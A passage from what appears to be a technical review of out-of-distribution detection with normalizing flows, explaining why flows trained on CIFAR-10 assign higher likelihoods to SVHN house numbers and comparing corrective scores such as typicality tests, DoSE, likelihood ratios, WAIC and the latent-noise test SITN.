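Järve and colleagues suspect that one can always find coordinates in which the unfamiliar data are uniform. The construction that spreads a distribution evenly over a cube provides them, at least when the density of the unfamiliar data, n(x), is positive everywhere. In those coordinates, the density of the familiar data is p(x)/n(x), where p(x) is their density in the original coordinates. But finding those coordinates requires knowing n(x), so choosing them amounts to choosing a distribution for the unfamiliar data.

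Zhang and colleagues reject the assumption behind the argument, that unfamiliar inputs have positive density under the training distribution. They think it reasonable that the process behind CIFAR-10 would never produce a house number, even with infinitely many samples. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero, which no change of coordinates can raise. In the entropy identity, KL(Q, P) would be infinite and outweigh any difference in entropy. The observed reversals would then have to come from estimation error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that a poor fit may be part of the explanation.

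Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every density positive. This is true, but it does little to show that the paradox would persist in a perfect model. If the noise had a standard deviation of one brightness level and every value in a house-number image differed by ten levels from the nearest possible photograph, the image's log-density would still be more than 100,000 nats below that of a photograph. Their better point is that nobody knows whether the two distributions are separate. Zhang and colleagues, who assume that they are, agree that this cannot be tested. The assumption is also less plausible for subtler anomalies, such as a rare disease that looks like a common one.

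If the familiar and unfamiliar distributions overlap, a better density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues take familiar data from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian and unfamiliar data from the same curve centred at 2. The true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of 0.855, because large negative values also get low density, though few of them are unfamiliar. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the highest possible value for these two distributions, because larger numbers then get lower density.

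Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with images. They treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 images that it generated. The second model fit further generated images less well than the true density did (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45), but it was better at detecting celebrity faces (an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96). The difference in AUROC is small and comes from one pair of datasets, but better density estimation can't explain it, because the first model's density was exact by construction.

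### What "out-of-distribution" can mean without an alternative

An OOD input comes from a different distribution, so the term describes an input's origin rather than its content. If two distributions overlap, the same image could come from either. Zhang and Wischik therefore distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection. An outlier is an improbable observation under p(x), and low density is a reasonable way to look for one. But a sample from another distribution need not be an outlier, as the shrunken Gaussian shows.

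Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every score does no better than chance against some alternative distribution, so no score can work against all of them. If the score is the density of a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, flipping the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ produces one such alternative. All points then lie in two of the four quadrants, so the distribution has changed. But every point keeps its distance from the centre and hence its Gaussian density, so the scores have the same distribution as before. A different score could detect this change but would miss others. The theorem does not show that the missed alternatives matter in practice, so someone has to specify which ones do.

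The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says that the definition of "distribution" depends on the application, and that most work looks for inputs whose true label is not one of the classifier's labels. By that standard, a picture of a shoe is out-of-distribution for a digit classifier, but a digit in an unusual typeface is not. Some researchers also want to detect the unusual typeface, because changes of style can reduce accuracy too. A density over pixels reflects both kinds of difference and cannot indicate which one a user cares about.

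Li and colleagues give the example of a training set with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If the set has as many dogs as cats, and the breeds of each animal are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A perfect model of the breeds would therefore rank dogs as much less familiar than cats. That ranking is useless for detecting other animals, and a model that distinguished only dogs from cats would work better. Li and colleagues conclude that the density should cover only the differences that matter for the task, though these may be hard to specify even when the user knows what should count as OOD.

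Bishop's original concern was whether to trust a classifier's output, which is a separate question from whether the input is familiar. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the usual evaluation of OOD detectors depends on the task and the training data but not on the classifier being monitored. A perfect OOD detector would reject unfamiliar images that the classifier labels correctly and accept familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

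## What flows learn from images

The third premise of Bishop's rule is that a fitted density is accurate even away from the training data. If only this premise fails, a perfect model would detect house numbers as unfamiliar, and the reversed rankings come from errors in the trained models. Zhang and colleagues defend this explanation against the typical-set account. Other researchers have examined the internals of trained flows to identify these errors.

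### The argument for estimation error

Zhang and colleagues assume that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a density of zero. If so, trained models that give house numbers a higher density than photographs must be wrong about the house numbers. The conclusion follows, but nobody can test the assumption.

In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) tried to support the assumption by separating the collections with simple classifiers. A flat boundary separated MNIST from FashionMNIST completely. A network with three hidden units recognized 99.1% of SVHN images and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images. But distributions can be easy to separate and still overlap, as the standard Gaussian and its shrunken copy do.

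The perfect-model arguments about typicality, entropy and coordinates assume the opposite, that unfamiliar inputs have positive density under the true distribution. At most one of these assumptions is true for images of house numbers, so the two sides disagree there. They can still agree about subtler anomalies, which a perfect model could miss and estimation error could make even harder to detect.

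Both sides also rely on differences in volume. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones. Suppose a model wrongly assigns 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar images. Each of them then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million left for each familiar image. The model still generates familiar images 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on them is only 0.01 nats below that of a perfect model. With 100 unfamiliar images, an error of 0.0001 nats is enough to make each one more likely than a familiar image.

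The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is far larger, a factor of about 10⁹⁹⁴ in density, but in 3,072 dimensions a modest difference in width can produce it. If one region is 0.475 times as wide as another in every direction, its volume is 10⁹⁹⁴ times smaller, so with equal probability its density is 10⁹⁹⁴ times higher. If the smaller region's probability were only one in a billion, so that the model almost never generated images from it, the required width would fall only to 0.472. A flow can therefore generate good images and still have this error.

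Maximum likelihood training does little to prevent a flow from assigning high density to unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density exists that has the same values on all the training images, and therefore the same training likelihood, but arbitrarily high values on the unfamiliar ones. The construction keeps the original density in tiny balls around the training images and moves the remaining probability into tiny balls around the unfamiliar ones.

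Zhang and colleagues showed that a better solution exists for at least one pair. They trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of FashionMNIST and lower that of MNIST. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out FashionMNIST images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Kirichenko and colleagues did the same with Real NVP on three pairs of datasets. However, a flow they trained to reject celebrity faces still gave SVHN about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10, so the correction for one kind of unfamiliar image did not extend to others.

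### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the error to the way coupling layers earn a high likelihood. If b is the part of the image that a layer copies and a is the part that it changes, we can write the result as

new a = exp(s(b)) · (a − m(b))

where m(b) acts as a prediction of a. The layer's log-determinant is the sum of the s values, so training favours large ones. But a large s also magnifies the prediction errors, and the Gaussian base density penalizes large latent values. If the errors are about 0.1, the layer can multiply them by 10 and gain ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for each value. If they are about 0.01, it can multiply them by 100 and gain 4.6 nats.

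Real NVP usually splits the image like a checkerboard, so every pixel a layer changes is next to pixels it copies unchanged. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours in any image, so they predict each other well. In Kirichenko and colleagues' plots, a flow trained on clothing accurately predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits, and one trained on ImageNet did the same for celebrity faces. The scales were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of a single colour, which are common in images of digits and house numbers.

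This mechanism can also explain why the constant-volume Glow reversed the ranking even though its log-determinant was the same for every image. With fixed scales, smaller prediction errors still put the latent vector closer to the centre of the Gaussian.

The latent vectors also retained visible structure from the picture. When Kirichenko and colleagues arranged them as images, the edges of a digit were visible in the output of a flow trained on clothing, especially after they averaged over 40 draws of the noise added to the pixels. In another test, they randomized the latent values for a central square of 10 × 10 pixels and ran a flow trained on CelebA backwards. The rest of the picture stayed almost unchanged, and a face appeared in the square, even when the picture was a house number. The flow had therefore learned something about faces, but this did not keep the likelihood of house numbers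 low.

To test the explanation, they stopped the layers from using neighbouring pixels to make predictions. In one flow, trained on clothing, each layer predicted one half of the image from the other. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, but the next two layers made almost perfect predictions, even for digits. A network trained on clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom, so the first layer must have stored information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could recover it. Another flow split the image into quadrants, so that information had to pass through several layers before it could return to the quadrant it came from. With this split, clothing had a higher average likelihood than digits, but a flow trained on CelebA still gave SVHN slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

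Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers had a similar effect. When all information had to pass through 50 or 10 numbers, the flow gave clothing much higher likelihoods than digits, but SVHN's likelihoods again remained slightly higher than CelebA's. These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism because the training data and the objective stayed the same. They also show either that the mechanism is not the only cause or that the changes did not remove it completely.

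Replacing the pixels worked better. Kirichenko and colleagues passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and fitted Real NVP to the 1,792 features it produced. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
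| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so lower dimension probably does not explain the whole improvement. EfficientNet had already learned from labels to distinguish many kinds of object, so the flow did not have to learn those differences itself.

### Features shared by all photographs

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured how much of the likelihood such local patterns can account for. They subtracted the average of the surrounding 3 × 3 block from each pixel and recorded how often each difference occurred. Adding up the log-probabilities of an image's differences gave a crude score that ignores everything beyond a pixel's immediate surroundings. Its rank correlation with the likelihoods of a full Glow was above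 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Small Glows that processed only patches of 8 × 8 pixels reached correlations above 0.95.

Schirrmeister and colleagues also tested whether an image's visible content affects its likelihood. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. They combined the strengths from one image with the positions from another. The result looks like the image that supplied the positions, but its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with that of the image it resembled.

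Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the very broad 80 Million Tiny Images ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. However, rank correlation ignores any constant difference between two models' scores, and a flow trained on house numbers does score house numbers better than a flow trained on photographs does. The likelihood therefore contains some information about the training collection, but the much larger differences between smooth and detailed images obscure it.

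Glow processes an image at three scales and sets aside half of its values after each of the first two. The last scale's contributions to the likelihood had an average correlation of 0.26 between models, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the early-scale values of one image with the last-scale values of another, the last scale alone determined which object appeared. The flow therefore encodes objects mainly in the last scale, which has the least influence on the likelihood.

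Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, encourage this reliance on local patterns. With fully connected layers instead, a Glow trained on FashionMNIST detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.81, up from 0.15, although its density score worsened from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. Just and Ghosal found a similar trade-off among autoregressive flows, which transform each pixel using the ones before it, with dense rather than convolutional networks:

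| Model trained on FashionMNIST | Average log-likelihood of clothing | AUROC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Small masked autoregressive flow | 613 | 0.918 |
| Large masked autoregressive flow | 1,749 | 0.735 |
| Block neural autoregressive flow | 1,906 | 0.5 |

Detection got worse as the density improved, as one would expect if the extra capacity goes into local detail. Just and Ghosal's results on CIFAR-10 are harder to accept. They report an AUROC of 1.0 against SVHN even for a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, whereas Wang and colleagues obtained 0.02 with essentially the same model. Just and Ghosal's Gaussian gave SVHN an average log-likelihood of about −199,300, compared with 5,060 for CIFAR-10. Scaling the two datasets differently could cause such a gap, but the contradiction has no established explanation.

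### Likelihood and file size

An image that is easy to predict from its own pixels is also easy to compress. PNG, a common file format, replaces each value by its difference from a prediction based on neighbouring pixels, much as a coupling layer does. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, used the size of losslessly compressed files as a measure of complexity. They compared it with the log-likelihoods from Glow and PixelCNN++ on 12 collections of images. The correlations were:

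| File format | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST | PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | −0.94 | −0.96 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| JPEG2000 | −0.90 | −0.94 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| FLIF | −0.90 | −0.94 | −0.77 | −0.78 |

The 12 collections include single-colour images and random noise, and such extremes strengthen a correlation. But Serrà and colleagues also varied complexity directly by dividing noise images into blocks, replacing each block with its average colour, and increasing the block size from one pixel to the whole image. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at each step, although none of the images contained an object.

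PNG file size fails on SVHN almost exactly as Glow's likelihood does. When larger files count as less familiar, file size has an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.083 for Glow. On photographs of similar complexity, the likelihood did better than file size, scoring 0.621 to file size's 0.414 for CelebA and 0.609 to 0.356 for traffic signs. Part of that advantage is probably spurious because, as Schirrmeister and colleagues point out, Serrà and colleagues used training images as the familiar set. Under this comparison, even CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.564.

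The PixelCNN++ results show that the link between image complexity and likelihood also appears in models without coupling layers or an invertible network. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports it for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In these models, complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood bound from the least noisy steps, where only fine detail is missing.

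### Thin regions with high density

These findings explain which images receive high likelihoods, but not why flows never generate them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposes that simple images lie in regions so thin that they hold almost no probability despite their high density. A thin region has a low local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which an image can change without leaving the region. For example, a point on a circle in a plane has a local intrinsic dimension of 1.

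Suppose a three-dimensional model is a mixture of two Gaussians. The familiar one is a flat sheet with a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The unfamiliar one is a needle with a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. Even if the needle holds only 0.1% of the probability, its centre is 10 times as dense as the sheet's, because each dimension that a region loses makes its volume 10,000 times smaller. If the unfamiliar region had more dimensions than the familiar one, giving it a high density would require a lot of probability, and the model would start to generate such images. This fits the finding that flows trained on photographs fail on house numbers but not the other way round.

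Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local intrinsic dimension from the Jacobian of the map that turns latent vectors into images. Each singular value is the factor by which the map stretches one direction. If a singular value is close to zero, moving the latent vector in that direction hardly changes the image. The estimate is the number of singular values above a threshold τ. It depends on τ because none of the singular values of a flow's Jacobian is exactly zero. They choose τ so that the estimates for training images match those of a standard method, which counts the main directions of variation among an image's nearest neighbours in the training set.

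As the explanation predicts, a flow trained on clothing gave digits higher likelihoods than clothing but lower intrinsic dimensions. Accepting only images for which both values were high raised the AUROC from 0.073 to 0.951 on this pair, and from 0.063 to 0.936 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the AUROC rose only from 0.391 to 0.655. These figures are optimistic because, at each false-alarm rate, they use the pair of thresholds that detects the most unfamiliar images, which a user could not know in advance. The method also cannot score below the likelihood alone, since the thresholds can be set to ignore the intrinsic dimension.

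Kamkari and colleagues dispute that poor fit causes the paradox, because the flow trained on clothing also gave digits higher likelihoods than images it had generated. But in Zhang and colleagues' example with a million images, the unfamiliar images are also more probable than nearly everything the model generates. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that the two collections do not overlap, which implies that the true density of digits is close to zero and the model's is too high. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call an error in such a small volume a poor fit. Kamkari and colleagues describe the shape of the region where the error occurs, and the work on local patterns explains why house numbers and digits fall in it.

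### The choice of base distribution

The standard Gaussian base distribution is another possible source of error. Its density forms a single connected region, while images of trousers and sneakers may form separate clusters. An invertible continuous map cannot split a connected region, so some density has to remain between the clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, showed this with a small coupling flow trained on two clusters of points in a plane. Training points had an average log-likelihood of −3.25, and unfamiliar points in the gap had an only slightly lower average of −4.87. With a mixture of two Gaussians as the base, the average for the unfamiliar points dropped to −40.11.

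Kamoi and Kobayashi then trained Glow on only the trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST and assigned each class its own Gaussian. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 with a single Gaussian to 2,680 with two. The mixture also lowered the likelihoods of SVHN under models trained on part of CIFAR-10. They used small subsets because a full dataset would need many clusters, and the Gaussians had to be far apart for the method to work.

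But separate clusters cannot be the main cause of the reversal. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained flows with a single Gaussian on only trousers or only sneakers, which left no second cluster to separate, and the flows still had the problem. The mixture may have helped mainly because widely separated Gaussians leave a large region of low density, into which many unfamiliar images fall. Having one Gaussian per class is not enough by itself. In Ardizzone and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a flow with one Gaussian per label, trained with the plain likelihood objective, detected unfamiliar images no better than a flow trained only for density.

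### Whether residual flows learn the same things

Kirichenko and colleagues studied coupling flows and only hypothesized that their conclusions extend to other types, including invertible residual networks. A residual block x + g(x) has no mask and changes all pixels at once, so it has no copied half from which to predict the other, and nowhere for one layer to store information for the next in the way they observed.

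The preference for smooth images does not depend on masks. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. When both are divided by √2 to preserve lengths, the pixels' sum has a variance of 1.95 and their difference has a variance of 0.05. To turn such pairs into a standard Gaussian, a linear flow has to stretch the difference by 1/√0.05, or about 4.5. An image in which the two pixels are always equal then has a latent value of zero in the stretched direction, where the Gaussian is densest. A residual block can stretch by a factor of less than 2, so reaching 4.5 takes at least three blocks, but the result is the same. Wang and colleagues' Gaussian, which has neither masks nor convolutions, also reverses the ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

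Depth also allows a residual flow to form thin regions. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.94, which the Residual Flow's settings allow, 50 blocks could in principle stretch a direction by a factor of more than 10¹⁴ on the way to the latent space. The inverse map would shrink that direction by the same factor.

Direct tests support this. Kim and Yoon's Residual Flow reversed the ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN even more strongly than Glow did. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) compares a residual flow with Glow and IDF, a flow that works on whole numbers. When the length of each image's latent vector was plotted against the image's complexity, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA formed more clearly separated groups for Glow and the residual flow than for IDF. In this respect the residual flow behaved like a coupling flow, and the paper identifies complexity as the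 root cause of the unreliable likelihoods. Neither test examined the individual blocks, so the details of how a residual flow exploits local correlations remain unknown.

Work from 2026 is consistent with this explanation. The faint noise that corrected the ranking of house numbers in Kim and Yoon's experiment also makes each pixel harder to predict from its neighbours. Kim and colleagues found that reversals are rare in tabular data, where columns have no neighbours in this sense. Flows built from transformers may differ, since their layers can use distant parts of an input as easily as nearby ones. Cao and colleagues say this global coupling makes it harder to judge one segment of a speech recording on its own. They also consider continuous flows understudied for OOD detection.

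## Scores that correct or replace the likelihood

Flows give high likelihoods to smooth images, whatever they show. Since 2018, researchers have proposed scores that use a trained density model without assuming that a high likelihood means an image is familiar. Most correct the likelihood, either by treating unusually high values as suspicious or by comparing the model's values with those from other models. Two proposals from 2026 go beyond such corrections, one by examining the latent vector and the other by adding noise to the image before the flow scores it.

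### Flagging unusually high likelihoods too

Nalisnick and colleagues turned the definition of the typical set into a test for a batch of M inputs, based on the gap between their average negative log-likelihood and the entropy H:

ε = | −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H |

They estimated the entropy H as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. Averaging over images generated by the model instead made detection clearly worse. To set the threshold, they drew many random batches of M images from a held-out part of the familiar collection and chose ε so that only 1% of these batches exceeded it. The test needs no OOD data and no further training.

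Averaging the log-likelihoods of M images divides their random spread by √M. If the means of two collections differ by one standard deviation of the single-image values, the difference is hard to see in one image but amounts to five standard deviations in a batch of 25. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. The 42% is a detection rate at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, where guessing would detect only about 1%. Serrà and colleagues later listed it as an AUROC of 0.420, which made the test look worse than guessing.

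Larger batches do not help when both collections have the same average likelihood. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave NotMNIST letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged about 1% of letter batches even at M = 25. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average for CIFAR images was closer to H than that for CelebA's own test images, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images and accept the faces.

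A system that must decide about a single photograph can only use M = 1, where the score is the distance between the image's log-likelihood and the training average. In Serrà and colleagues' experiments with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this score raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.845 against SVHN but lowered it from 0.621 to 0.458 against CelebA. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, found the same weakness in a continuous flow. CIFAR-10 contains both very smooth and very detailed photographs, so its likelihoods vary widely, while those of the CelebA faces cluster near the middle of that range. The faces therefore score as more typical of CIFAR-10 than many of its own photographs.

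Morningstar and colleagues extended the idea to several statistics of the model. Their density of states estimator (DoSE) measures how common each statistic's value is among the training images. The version for flows uses the log-likelihood, the latent log-density and the log-determinant. It fits a smoothed histogram h_k to the training values of each statistic T_k, and the OOD score is

S(x) = −Σ_k log h_k(T_k(x))

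DoSE can expose errors that cancel in the likelihood. For example, an image may have an unusually low latent density and an unusually high log-determinant that add up to a normal total. DoSE works with any trained model and needs neither labels nor OOD data. But in Bomatter and colleagues' tests, it was only slightly better than the typicality score, with AUROCs of 0.802 versus 0.790 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.432 versus 0.421 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Both scores ranked some of the smoothest CIFAR-10 photographs as the most unfamiliar images of all, because such high likelihoods are rare in the training set too.

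### Subtracting the likelihood of a second model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an image into a background and the objects that give it meaning. They train a second model, p₀, to capture mainly the background, and then use the difference

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where a low value suggests that x is unfamiliar. The background model has the same architecture as the main one, but it trains on familiar images in which random values replace a share μ of the pixels. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states the assumption behind this design, which is that such noise damages the objects more than the background.

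Suppose the plain background of a digit contributes −200 nats to its log-likelihood and the strokes contribute −900, under both the main model and the background model. For a picture of a shirt, the background contributes −500 under both models, but the details contribute −1,000 under the main model and −1,300 under the background model. The digit has the higher log-likelihood under the main model, −1,100 compared with −1,500. But the log-likelihood ratio is 0 for the digit and 300 for the shirt, so the shirt is ranked as more familiar when the ratio is used as the score.

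Ren and colleagues tested the ratio with PixelCNN++. For a model trained on clothing, an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels. Using the ratio instead of the likelihood raised the AUROC against digits from 0.089 to 0.994, and the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.095 to 0.931. The ratio follows Le Lan and Dinh's advice to measure density relative to a stated alternative.

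Ren and colleagues tuned the background model's noise level μ and its penalty on large weights with OOD data from a different collection than the one used in the final test. When they tuned the clothing model on NotMNIST letters, the best setting used 30% noise and later reached an AUROC of 0.996 against digits. When they tuned it on slightly corrupted pictures of clothing, which requires no real OOD data, the best setting used 10% noise and reached 0.958. This second setting reached only 0.414 on the letters, so a background model that works well for digits can fail on letters.

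Serrà and colleagues use a lossless image compressor in place of the background model. A file format that stores an image in few bits in effect treats the image as probable, since a code of k bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, the score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x)

and a high value suggests that x is unfamiliar. For instance, a photograph might take 3.4 bits per dimension under the flow and 5.6 as a file, giving −2.2. A house number that takes 2.4 and 3.9 would score −1.5. The flow gives the house number a higher likelihood, but its advantage over the compressor is smaller, so the house number counts as less familiar.

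This correction needs no OOD data and no second model, but the result depends on the compressor. With Glow, Serrà and colleagues obtained these AUROCs:

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

JPEG2000 was the best choice for house numbers but no better than guessing for digits. As in the file-size comparison, using training images as the familiar set makes the figures somewhat too high. With FLIF, even CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618, so this choice probably accounts for much of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100. The method is also hard to apply to data without a good compressor.

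Likelihood regret, from Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, compares the model with a version of itself that has trained a little longer on the single input x:

LR(x) = log p_θ(x)(x) − log p_θ(x)

Here θ are the original parameters and θ(x) are the parameters after the extra training. This training should raise the likelihood of a familiar input only slightly, because the model already fits it well, and raise the likelihood of an unfamiliar input more. The score needs no OOD data, but it is slow because it requires optimization for every input. Xiao and colleagues designed it for variational autoencoders, where many earlier corrections failed, and reported that it detected OOD inputs best overall among the scores they compared. A flow would need a strict limit on the extra training, since it could keep raising the density of one image by concentrating probability around it.

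### Disagreement among several models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train five models from different starting weights and combine their log-likelihoods:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p_θ(x) − variance of log p_θ(x)

WAIC stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models. A low value suggests an unfamiliar input, because all five models have to fit the training data but may extrapolate differently, so their likelihoods should vary more on unfamiliar images. The balance between the mean and the variance is partly arbitrary. Measuring log-likelihoods in bits instead of nats multiplies the mean by 1.44 and the variance by 2.08, which can change the ranking.

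Choi and colleagues also gave a reason to expect WAIC to fail. They fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian and found that WAIC, like the likelihood, was highest at the centre. WAIC should therefore accept atypical inputs near the centre, where their Glow models placed the house numbers of SVHN. To their surprise, it detected SVHN almost perfectly. Serrà and colleagues quote AUROCs of 1.000 for SVHN and 0.997 for CelebA, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection.

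Nalisnick and colleagues reported that they could not replicate this success, and Ren and colleagues obtained only 0.146 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with five PixelCNN++ models. Bomatter and colleagues obtained 0.332 with five continuous flows. They found that the variance was about the same for photographs and house numbers, and suggested that their training method produces more consistent likelihoods than Glow's. WAIC's success seems to depend on how unstable the models are, which makes it a poor general remedy. It also requires five times as much computation for training.

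### Checking whether the latent vector looks like noise

A flow should map familiar images to Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image's latent vector should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Bomatter and colleagues use this property to test single images. Their method, Signal in the Noise (SITN), treats the entries as a sample and computes two statistics, neither of which uses the likelihood.

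The Anderson–Darling statistic checks the overall distribution of the entries. Let z₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th smallest entry and Φ(z) the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. Then

A = −d − (1/d) Σ (2i − 1) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍d+1−i₎))]

The statistic A measures the gap between the share of entries below each value and the share expected for a Gaussian, with extra weight on the tails. It averages about 1 for true Gaussian noise and rises if the entries have the wrong mean, spread or shape. It can detect changes that the typicality test misses. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.8 and mean 0.6 in every coordinate, likelihoods were typical, but A would be in the hundreds.

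Rearranging the entries does not change A. A latent vector could therefore have a perfect bell curve of values and still show a smooth gradient or the outline of a digit. The second statistic looks for such patterns by writing the vector as a sum of waves and recording the power of each wave:

C = standard deviation of the powers / mean of the powers

For independent Gaussian noise, the powers follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so C is about 1. C rises if a few waves dominate, and would be about 39 for a vector made of a single wave. C detects only correlations between entries at fixed distances from each other, so it can miss other kinds of dependence.

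Bomatter and colleagues combine the two statistics by ranking each among its values for held-out familiar images and taking the larger rank. If an image's A is higher than that of 90% of these images and its C is higher than that of 98%, its score is 0.98. An image therefore counts as unfamiliar if either statistic is unusually high.

The combined score needs a further calibration before it can control false alarms. If the statistics were independent, for example, the larger rank would exceed 0.95 for 9.75% of familiar images, not 5%. Bomatter and colleagues therefore split the held-out images into two halves. They use one half to rank each statistic and the other to find the threshold that the combined score exceeds for a chosen share α of familiar images. With n held-out images in total, their bound on the false-alarm rate, at confidence 1 − δ, is

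α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

For n = 5,000, the number of held-out CIFAR-10 images, and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to 0.146. A target of 5% therefore guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is below about 20%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about a million images. In practice, the measured rate was close to the target. The guarantee assumes that later familiar inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and it does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the test misses. It is also not specific to these statistics, since held-out familiar data can calibrate any score in a similar way.

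Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with five other scores, using one continuous flow for each familiar collection and five for WAIC. The AUROCs were:

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Complexity (PNG) | WAIC | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.671 |
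| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.986 |

SITN was best on five of the six pairs and nearly tied on the sixth. It was the only score whose AUROC never fell below 0.5. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and compression artefacts, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for the likelihood. It did worst on reduced contrast, at 0.60. Its AUROC of 0.671 against CelebA is better than guessing but too low for a useful warning.

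The method handles images with large plain backgrounds poorly, because the background remains visible in the latent vector and makes the distribution of its values far from Gaussian. This also happens with CIFAR-10's own photographs, so some familiar images received the highest possible OOD score. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network architecture is the cause. Calibration controls the overall false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, but the false alarms are mainly familiar images of this kind, and more unfamiliar images go undetected.

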